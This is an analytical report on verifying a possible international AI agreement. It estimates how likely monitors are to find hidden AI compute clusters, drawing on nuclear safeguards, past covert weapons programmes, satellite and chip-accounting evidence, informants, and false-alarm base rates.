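The International Atomic Energy Agency has set more specific numbers for detection than most treaty bodies. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency then estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates are 7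 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium.

These times determine how soon inspectors should notice that material is missing. The agency's traditional goals are one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors do not measure every item, so they plan their sampling to give a 90% chance of detection where the agency wants high assurance, 50% for medium and 20% for low.

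Suppose a declared store holds 100 sealed containers, and a government would have to empty ten of them to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors who open 20 containers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one that is empty, while those who open seven have a 53% chance. The calculation requires a complete list of containers, which inspectors have only because the government declared them. The agency has no list of secret buildings to sample from, so it cannot calculate a comparable probability of finding one.

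Agreements on missiles also rely on declarations. New START, the US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites. Ifft reports that both sides were using their full quotas, and that inspectors arrived with detailed information about what they should find. He is highly confident in the counts of deployed missiles and bombers, but considers searching for undeclared objects one of the hardest tasks in verification.

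According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), International Atomic Energy Agency inspections largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, and the programme's discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader powers in countries that accept it. The agency now checks a country's declarations for inconsistencies with satellite images, trade records and environmental samples, then reaches a judgment about the country as a whole.

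An AI agreement could copy the method for declared chips, with a significant quantity measured in H100-equivalents and a conversion time measured in months of training. The quantity would need regular revision because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics.

### Six covert programmes

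The table lists six covert weapons programmes and sites, with the time between the start of the work and its discovery. The starting dates are approximate, and some are open to dispute.

| Programme or site | Start | Discovery | Years hidden | What revealed it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1979 | 6 | An anthrax leak that killed local people; a defector revealed the scale in 1989 | American accusations, then private pressure and site visits; Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
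| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector | UN-backed inspectors dismantled it; sanctions continued |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group | Negotiations and a temporary halt; UN sanctions from 2006 |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence | More sanctions; limits under a 2015 deal; American bombing in 2025 |
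| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence, including photographs from inside | An Israeli air strike within months |
| North Korea's uranium enrichment | about 1997 | 2002 | 5 | American intelligence, partly on purchases abroad | The US ended oil shipments; North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 |

None of these discoveries came from routine inspection of declared sites. People with inside knowledge contributed to several of them, and an accident exposed the Soviet programme. American analysts had seen the Syrian building in satellite images before 2007 but did not know what it was until photographs from inside confirmed its purpose.

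Discovery could also be incomplete. American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in 2002, but outsiders did not see a working plant until 2010, when North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists. A rival that suspected a hidden cluster might likewise spend years sure that the chips existed but unable to locate them.

By Nitze's test, the record is mixed. Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian site were discovered before they were operating, so other governments had time to respond. Iraq had not yet built a bomb, but inspectors got the access they needed only because Iraq had lost a war. North Korea tested a plutonium weapon in 2006, four years after it was accused of having a uranium programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade after the anthrax leak, partly because Moscow blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

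Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification, much as Iklé had feared, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The table supports him only in part. Iran fits his view, because it built Fordow after the world had found Natanz and the UN had begun to act, so discovery and sanctions did not deter a second secret plant. Syria fits it less well, because Israel bombed its reactor before it ever ran. But Syria could do little in return, and neither the United States nor China could count on such a weak response from the other.

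### From the record to a monthly rate

The median time to discovery in the table is 5.5 years, or 66 months. If monitors had the same chance each month of finding a programme that was still hidden, half the programmes would remain hidden after 66 months, so e^(−66m) = 1/2, where m is the monthly detection rate. This gives m = ln 2 / 66, or about 1.05% a month, and the chance of discovery within twelve months is 1 − e^(−12 × 0.0105), or 12%. A median of five years would give a rate of 1.2% a month and a 13% chance of discovery within twelve months.

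This rate is an illustration based on six cases. It falls well short of the 32% chance of detection within 12 months that Gan's example requires, but over ten years it would give a 72% chance of discovery. At that rate, a covert AI project would probably be found if it took a decade, but not if it took a year.

Other reasonable choices can change the result. If the Soviet programme counts as hidden until the defector's account in 1989, its figure rises from six years to 16, but the median stays at 5.5. If Iran's secret enrichment work counts from its beginnings in 1985 rather than from the construction of Natanz, the median rises to six years. Dividing the six discoveries by the combined 31 years that the programmes spent hidden gives a 1.6% chance of discovery a month, or 18% within a year. This is higher than the median implies because a constant rate with a median of 5.5 years would mean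 an average of about eight years in hiding, while the six programmes averaged just over five.

The most serious gap is that nobody can list the programmes that remain secret. If three more have each stayed hidden for 20 years, the six discoveries come from 91 years of hidden work, and the detection rate falls to 0.55% a month, or 6% within a year. The figures are also biased the other way, because monitors keep some discoveries secret at first. Western agencies had watched Fordow for some time before the American, French and British leaders announced it in September 2009, so using the announcement date makes detection look slower than it was.

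The rate probably also changes over time. Allison and Herzog argue that detection improves in jumps after failures. The Additional Protocol followed the failure in Iraq, and trade tracking improved after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. Concealment tends to improve more steadily, because much of the improvement comes from commercial technology. Allison and Herzog expect AI to help with both. Their model starts with detection well ahead, but they chose its starting values to explore the problem and do not present the results as predictions.

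The two quickest discoveries, Natanz and Fordow, were in Iran, which many intelligence agencies already suspected. The United States and China would watch each other at least as closely. But the Soviet Union is the only great power in the table, and no full account of its programme emerged for 16 years, even though American intelligence had no higher priority than the Soviet military. The Soviet case may be a better guide to a US-China agreement than the other five.

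### How AI clusters differ from enrichment plants

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects AI agreements to share several difficulties with nuclear ones. They would have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect secrets, withstand well-funded cheaters, and account for whole national stocks of items that also have peaceful uses. The main difference he names is that governments give AI security a lower priority and so are less willing to accept costly verification, though he says this may change as the risks become more pressing.

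Enrichment plants and AI clusters can be exposed in some of the same ways. Both need specialised equipment that few suppliers can make, so purchases can reveal them, as they helped to reveal North Korea's enrichment programme. Both also need a building, power and staff who might talk. Allison and Herzog explain that nuclear monitors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium because the later work on a bomb can take place in a small laboratory. Chips are similarly the hardest part of AI work to hide.

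An AI cluster is nevertheless harder to recognise than a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors can find traces of uranium on a cloth wipe long after the work has stopped, but chips leave nothing comparable. Enrichment plants are also rare, and a country with a few reactors has little reason to own a secret one. Daley places AI clusters between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve customers and a forbidden project at different times.

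Finding the chips would therefore not always prove a violation, unless the rules banned undeclared chips, as the MIRI draft would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but that no equivalent exists for detecting what harm an AI system might do.

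Timing may be the most important difference. Iran needed years to build Natanz and fill it with centrifuges, and other governments used some of that time to find it and respond. A government with enough chips in storage could install 10,000 of them in an existing building within months. Many of those chips would also exist before any agreement began, just as the nuclear powers already had plutonium and uranium when they started to negotiate. Inspectors would have no new purchases of those chips to trace, and would depend on old sales records and on people willing to talk.

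## How likely a hidden AI cluster is to be found

Researchers have estimated which data centers outsiders can recognize, how many chips they can trace to an owner, and how much informants and intelligence agencies could add to detection. They work mostly from public information, so they probably understate what a major intelligence service could find. But they know most about data centers that nobody tried to hide, so they overstate the chance of catching a determined cheater.

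### Detection by facility size

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, has the most detailed estimates by cluster size. They divide enforcement into three tasks for governments: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from slipping out of supervision, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, because smaller facilities look more like other buildings. Two of the eight proposals they reviewed contain no measures for this search.

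The main clue to a hidden cluster is its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes that heat usually stands beside the building or on its roof.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but monitors cannot rule it out |
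| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Monitors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

A cluster of 10,000 chips stands out because it fits in about 2,000 square metres but produces enough heat to need cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which also serve supermarkets and offices. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

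Other methods weaken in much the same way. Drones and aircraft show more detail than satellites, but they too show only the exterior, and a government can bar them from its airspace. Electricity records can reveal a load that stays flat day and night, which is unusual for an office or a shop. A utility would notice 10 megawatts of such demand, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the utility would have to share its records. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the suspect site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country.

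Outsiders can mostly recognise an unconcealed site once it reaches about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Of the two main proposals, the MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times below that threshold. Plan A addresses the risk of a covert project of 500,000 chips, which would be 50 times above the threshold if the chips were all in one place.

None of these judgments is a probability, so they can't go directly into the deterrence formula. Koopmanschap and Barten write that concealment has not been studied enough and that its effect is very uncertain. They note that their figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

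### Clymer's classifier

That analysis is by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who in 2025 published Data Center Classifier, a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a site is a data center. It correctly identified every data center above 10 megawatts in Clymer's sample. It missed the only four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The results fit what one would expect from cooling equipment, but four small sites are too few to show where detection fails. A classifier with a true success rate of 53% on small sites would still miss all four about one time in 20. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the change from failure to success could come anywhere in that range. A site of 4,000 chips might be as easy to recognise as one of 10,000, or as hard as one of 1,000.

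The perfect score on large sites is also uncertain, because *How to Catch a GPU* does not report how many large sites the sample included. If there were ten, a classifier with a true success rate of 74% would recognise all of them about one time in 20. If there were 30, the same would be true of a classifier with a success rate of 90%. The paper also does not report the false positive rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier mistook for data centers. Without it, we cannot estimate how many other buildings inspectors would have to check for every real cluster.

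A test like this can include only data centers that somebody has already located, and those are probably easier to spot than the ones nobody has found. Monitors would have to run the program over images of a whole country, looking for a cluster that its owner had tried to make look like something else. A success rate of nearly 100% on known sites is therefore more of an upper limit on the chance of finding a hidden cluster than an estimate of it.

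### What Epoch AI has found

The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the largest public search for AI data centers, had found about 15% of the AI compute that chip manufacturers had delivered by late 2025. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 large American sites it had located held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. The 15% figure has been widely cited, but TechSpot misreported it as the share in data centers too obscure for Epoch to find.

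The 85% figure is the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch had left out, not the share that volunteers with satellite images could already find. Most of the omitted compute wasn't hidden. Epoch had started with the biggest American sites and had not yet catalogued the others.

The coverage of Epoch AI's data center database has grown since. In September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, according to the database's *Methodology*. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to compare its estimates of the chips at each site with an estimate of all the chips ever sold.

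Even an exact figure would not give the probability of detecting a hidden cluster, because Epoch AI chooses sites mainly by size, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Its database now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment, an average of about 157 megawatts each. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would use about a sixteenth of that average. Epoch warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

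Epoch's searches also depend on leads that a covert project would try not to leave. They usually begin with a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or an entry in another database. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found freshly cleared land, and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the report, they would not have known which county to search. Analysts find some sites by accident, though. While looking for a Meta site, they came across two others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

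Some working data centers with tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI calls them rare among modern AI data centers and expects them to become rarer as chips draw more power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author contributed to Epoch's project, recommends using satellite images alongside other methods to monitor future agreements, which seems reasonable given what the images can show.

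### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Instead of searching for buildings, governments could watch the factories that make AI chips and track the chips from there. A hidden data center may be hard to tell from any other building, and searches for single large buildings may miss more as engineers get better at training one model across several sites. Chips are also closer to what an agreement tries to control, because nobody can train a large model without them, while a suspicious building may turn out to be a cold store.

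Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC dominates the special packaging that AI chips need, and only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there is no cluster size at which tracking new chips stops working. If tracking worked from the first day of an agreement, monitors would only have to find chips made before then, and that stock could not grow.

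Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips might be unaccounted for. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to individual companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 or two of the 500,000-chip projects in Plan A's scenario, although nobody knows whether any such cluster exists.

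"Traced" is too strong a word for these data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates starts with Nvidia's revenue, uses the company's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center sales, and splits that half between them using analysts' estimates. This gives an estimate of how many chips Microsoft or Google bought, but not the chips' serial numbers or addresses.

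Errors in estimates of chip purchases can be large compared with a hidden cluster. The analyst firm Omdia estimated that Meta acquired 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024. In January of that year, Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000, and Epoch has not confirmed whether it did. The difference of 116,000 chips would be enough for 11 clusters of 10,000.

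The figures for China are even less reliable. Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales there from the revenue of chips designed for the Chinese market, and attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. It does not explicitly model smuggled chips. Its separate median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these chips, which monitors would most like to locate, are presumably listed under other owners in the ownership data.

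Governments could do much better than Epoch, because they could demand sales records and send inspectors to count chips. They would also need only five companies' records to cover most of the stock, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Plan A's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips assumes this kind of access. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in giant data centers that use a power plant's worth of electricity, and inspectors would use records from Nvidia, TSMC and others to find the rest.

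Even that would not rule out a small covert project. To show that nobody had hidden 10,000 of the 20.2 million chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95% of them. Chip accounting can therefore limit very large covert projects, but smaller ones would have to be found in some other way.

Outsiders also cannot check the chip count at a declared site from above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power for computing, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the supply of Huawei's chips. Epoch reckons that its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the same error applied to the chip estimate, the 80% range would be 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips.

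### Plan A's estimate

Plan A's median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret Chinese project does not account for later detection. It also counts chips as hidden unless the United States has unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might already strongly suspect such a project. Members of the team had different intuitions about the estimate and remain substantially uncertain about it.

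What happens after the start matters as much as the number of chips. In Plan A's scenario, confidence that no covert project exists is very high by 2040, 11 years after the agreement begins. The record of covert weapons programmes suggests that monitors could come close to that level of confidence even with modest detection rates.

Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a covert project, and monitors have a 1.05% chance of finding such a project each month, the rate derived from the six weapons cases. Over 11 years, they would have a 75% chance of finding a project that existed. If they found nothing, the government should lower its estimate from 30% to about 10%, even though a real project would have had a one-in-four chance of escaping detection.

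| Time since the agreement began | Chance of having found a real project | Remaining suspicion if nothing has turned up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 27% |
| 5 years | 47% | 19% |
| 11 years | 75% | 10% |

A year without signs of a hidden cluster gives the government almost no evidence that none exists, so Plan A's reassurance by 2040 depends on its claim that covert research would be slow.

The detection rate is also uncertain, since a hidden cluster might be easier or harder to find than an enrichment plant. At half the rate, the chance of finding a real project within 11 years would fall to 50%, and finding nothing in that time would lower the suspicion that one exists only from 30% to 18%.

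### Informants and intelligence

Human sources exposed several of the covert weapons programmes, and they may be the best hope of finding a cluster that looks like an ordinary building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, ranks whistleblowers first among eight measures against covert projects, based on an informal judgment of costs and benefits. He would give them secure and anonymous ways to report, along with money and asylum for their families. He models the money on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's awards, which offer people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and have totalled more than $2 billion since 2010.

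A financial regulator can pay informants out of fines, but a secret government project pays no fine, so the other parties would have to fund the rewards. An employee of such a project also risks far more than a bank clerk does, so the offer of asylum may matter more than the money.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person who knows about a project independently has a 0.1% chance per year of informing on it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50. These figures are invented, but they show why small projects would be hard to expose through informants as well as by satellite.

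AI could further reduce the number of people involved. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and a covert project staffed mainly by AI would have few employees who could defect. But governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal and moral objections.

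Until then, fairly few people matter. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate. Intelligence agencies could follow where they work, intercept communications, and look for unusual chip rentals or hiring in financial records. Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, as they can already interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Searches might also turn up notes, since researchers need to record their experiments. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a covert project. These might catch few people, but they would make every genuine offer look risky.

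Some of these measures are untested or weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever used it. American intelligence agencies require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

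He also thinks AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because data centers and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. He calls clusters of about eight H100-equivalents effectively undetectable, though a project becomes easier to find when it tests its ideas at a larger scale.

### Combining the channels

No single method looks strong enough against a careful cheater, so the parties would rely on several. Suppose that satellites, chip accounting and informants each have a 30% chance of revealing a cluster within a year. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so the chance that at least one finds the cluster is 66%. But if any cluster that escaped one method also escaped the other two, the combined chance would still be 30%.

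The methods of detecting a hidden cluster are probably only partly independent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks normal may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That is true of some buildings, but both signals come from the same energy, which enters as electricity and leaves as heat, so a small cluster is hard to notice by either method. Good security would also weaken every method at once, because a government that keeps its secrets well may hide a building, falsify chip records and keep its staff silent.

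The next table shows how much this matters. In the middle row, half of all covert projects are well hidden and half are poorly hidden. Each method has a 5% chance of revealing a well-hidden project and a 55% chance of revealing a poorly hidden one, so its average is still 30%.

| Assumption | One method | Three methods together |
|---|---|---|
| All projects are equally hard to find, and the methods are independent | 30% | 66% |
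| Half of the projects are well hidden and half poorly hidden | 30% | 53% |
| The methods always succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

Three methods would find 53% of hidden projects on average, but 91% of the poorly hidden ones and only 14% of the well-hidden ones. A government that trusts its own security services would expect a 14% chance of being found. If the other parties have an 80% chance of confirming what they find and a 60% chance of responding in time, its effective detection probability would be about 7%. That is too low to deter it even if it would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 900 if caught, because deterrence would then require 10%. A less competent government with the same stakes would face about 44% and comply. Monitoring can thus deter most would-be cheaters without deterring the most capable ones.

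The chance of detection also grows with time. If the three methods are independent and each has a 30% chance of success in a year, together they would find 41% of projects within six months, 66% within a year and 88% within two years. The monthly detection rates of independent methods add up. Each method contributes about 0.03 findings a month, for a total of 0.09, almost three times the 0.0319 needed at the start of a pause in Gan's example. If the methods were perfectly correlated, the total would stay at 0.03, just below the rate needed, before allowing any time for confirmation or response.

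The parties would gain most from adding detection methods that fail for different reasons. A second satellite system would probably miss the same buildings as the first. Sales records held abroad are more useful because a cheating government cannot alter them. An informant can also reveal a site that produces no visible sign.

The same methods would not work equally well in the United States and China. A Chinese agency searching for a hidden American cluster could find leads in company announcements and the press, as Epoch does, and then check them against local permits. American analysts would have far fewer public documents to use in China. The United States has the advantage in chip records, because Nvidia and the largest buyers of its chips are American. Beijing would have to rely on American companies and officials for the records it needed to look for an American project, so Chinese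 negotiators would have good reason to demand access to those records before signing an agreement.

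## False alarms among thousands of ordinary data centers

As a search for hidden clusters becomes more sensitive, it also wrongly flags more ordinary sites. The earlier example used three independent methods that together find 66% of clusters in a year. If each method also wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sites, the three together flag 14% of them. The harm depends on how many ordinary sites resemble a cluster, and on what happens to a government when monitors wrongly flag one of its sites.

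### Counting the candidates

Nobody has a complete list of the world's data centers. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers had a power capacity above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and that 335 to 1,325 had a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals.

To count the largest sites, Pilz and Heim started with the 84 main data centers that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported between them, and guessed that at least 80% of these exceeded 100 megawatts. They assumed that China had half as many, added some for other companies and arrived at about 140. As a check, they estimated how much electricity such sites could plausibly be using, which allowed for at most 225. For small sites, they compared industry directories, which implied totals from just under 5,000 to about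 21,000. They expect that they missed many data centers, especially sites in China and small ones that companies run for themselves. Governments could also have concealed large military data centers, though Pilz and Heim saw little evidence of this.

The number of large sites has probably grown since. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, the biggest cloud and internet companies ran 1,360 large data centers at the end of 2025. If most of these exceed 10 megawatts, they alone reach the top of the 2023 range, even though these companies hold only 48% of the world's data center capacity. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) reports that the group's capacity grew 36% in a year and that companies are planning or building another 915 sites.

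The directories also omit the power capacity of many sites, which monitors would need to screen them by size. Data Center Map has 13,525 listings, some of which share a location, but power figures for only 5,010, according to its *About our Data* page. A commercial dataset described in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 675 very large American sites but gives the power capacity of only 397.

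Many buildings that are not data centers resemble them in satellite images or electricity meter readings. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Mines are probably the hardest to tell from an AI cluster, because they are also halls of chips that run day and night and give off their power as heat. Pilz and Heim estimate that China was using about 5 gigawatts for mining at one point before its government banned it in 2021. Some of the old mines may still have the grid connections that a hidden cluster would need.

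Chip factories, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses can also draw a steady 10 megawatts. A cluster of 100 H100s uses 0.1 megawatts, so the sites that could be mistaken for one include ordinary businesses, of which the United States alone has millions.

Even a site that monitors have correctly identified as a data center may not contain a hidden AI cluster. Pilz and Heim note that AI clusters and general-purpose ones use similar buildings and servers, so they are hard to tell apart without knowing which chips they contain. A hidden cluster could therefore be in a data center that its owner says hosts banking software.

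### Why most flags would be wrong

The base rate is the share of candidate sites that are hidden clusters. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, a round number within the 2023 range for large data centers, and one is a hidden cluster. Suppose also that monitors use a method that flags 90% of hidden clusters and 5% of ordinary sites. The 5% is invented, since even the satellite classifier described earlier has no published false positive rate.

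The method will probably flag the cluster, but it will also flag about 50 of the 999 ordinary sites. The chance that a given flag is correct is therefore 0.9 divided by 50.9, or 1.8%. With 20,000 candidates, which is roughly the number of data centers above 0.1 megawatts, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

A second check on the flagged sites would remove most of the false alarms if, for example, it confirmed 90% of real clusters, wrongly confirmed 2% of innocent sites, and made its errors independently of the first check.

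| | 1,000 candidates | 20,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent sites flagged by the first check | 50 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| Innocent sites still flagged after the second check | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that a remaining flag is right | 45% | 3.9% |
| Chance that the cluster is still flagged | 81% | 81% |

With the second check, monitors miss 19% of clusters instead of 10%. They could have avoided the extra misses only with a far better first check. For half its flags to be right among 1,000 candidates, a single check that finds 90% of clusters would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary data centers.

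These figures also assume that a cluster exists. If none does, every flagged site is a false alarm. If the monitors think there is a 30% chance of one, a site that fails both checks has only about a 20% chance of being a cluster.

The second check also loses much of its value if it responds to the same features as the first, as satellite images and electricity records partly do. A paper mill might fail one check and pass the other, but a cryptocurrency mine could fail both. Suppose 10 of the 50 false alarms are mines that also fail the second check, and each of the other 40 sites has a 2% chance of failing it. About 11 innocent sites would then remain on the list, and each remaining flag would have only a 7% chance of being correct.

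Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising because AI chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. That should help monitors miss fewer clusters, but it does less to reduce false alarms because mines and smelters are hot too. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a cheater could disguise a data center as another energy-intensive facility, or place it inside a power plant. A second check would therefore be more useful if it tested for something that innocent facilities that look similar don't have, such as purchases of AI chips.

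The base rate also differs from place to place. According to Synergy Research Group, Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together hold 17% of the capacity run by the biggest cloud and internet companies, and 20 regions hold 60%. A cluster in one of those regions would have many ordinary data centers nearby, while a 10-megawatt cooling plant in a remote province would have few. Negotiators in 1963 could reason the same way about Soviet earthquakes, most of which occurred in two regions. But a cheater can choose where to build and would probably pick a crowded region.

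### Missing a cluster or accusing an innocent

Monitors can reduce false alarms without new equipment by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a site, but they will then miss more clusters. Suppose they score each site on its images and power use, and flag every site that scores above a cut-off. In the next table, the scores of innocent sites and hidden clusters follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cut-off gives the 90% and 5% used above.

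| Share of innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the cluster | False alarms among 1,000 sites | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 10 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 1 | 30% |

The best row depends on the deterrence threshold. If a cheater would gain 100 and lose 900, monitors need only a 10% chance of detection, so they could set a cut-off strict enough that they almost never flag an innocent site. For a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, they would need 67% and would have to accept about six false alarms per 1,000 sites. For a gain of 10,000 and a loss of 900, they would need 92% and would have to accept about 62 per 1,000. These figures depend on the assumed curves and leave out failures to confirm a violation or respond in time. But the more cheaters stand to gain, the more false alarms monitors must be willing to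 raise.

Avenhaus reaches a similar result in his general model of arms control, in which the inspector chooses a false alarm rate and credibly announces it in advance. The inspector does best with the lowest rate that leaves the other side no worse off complying than cheating. A lower rate would fail to deter, and a higher one would harm both sides with unnecessary false alarms.

If the inspector cannot commit to inspecting, false alarms give it more reason to stop, and in Avenhaus's model the partner then cheats some of the time. Suppose inspections catch 90% of violations and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant partners. A false accusation lowers the inspector's payoff by 100, and catching a violation instead of missing it raises the payoff by 900. The partner cheats about 0.6% of the time, or about 2.4% if the false alarm rate is 20%.

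*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies coalitions of governments that jointly own a deterrent and need a voting rule to decide when to retaliate. The choice of rule also trades off credible deterrence against the risk of escalating over a false alarm. Suppose four governments each judge a site separately, and each is correct as often as the first check above.

| Votes needed to accuse | Chance of accusing a real cluster | Share of innocent sites accused |
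|---|---|---|
| One of four | 99.99% | 18.5% |
| Three of four | 95% | 0.05% |
| All four | 66% | less than 0.001% |

In the example, a three-out-of-four vote is far more reliable than any single government's judgment only because the governments make independent mistakes. In practice, allies share intelligence, and if all four relied on the same American satellite images, their vote would be no more reliable than one government's judgment.

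### The threshold with false accusations

The formula for the deterrence threshold assumed that a government that complies is safe from punishment. Let q be the probability that the other parties punish a compliant government by mistake. Complying is then worth −qL on average instead of 0, and it pays at least as well as cheating when:

(1 − p)G − pL ≤ −qL

Here p is the total chance that a cheater is punished, for whatever reason. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives G + qL ≤ p(G + L), so the new threshold is:

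p ≥ (G + qL) / (G + L)

If G is 100, L is 900 and q is 5%, the threshold is 145 / 1,000, or 14.5%, compared with 10% without false accusations. The next table keeps G at 100 and varies L.

| Loss if punished (L) | Threshold with no false accusations | Threshold if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 68% |
| 900 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 99,900 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

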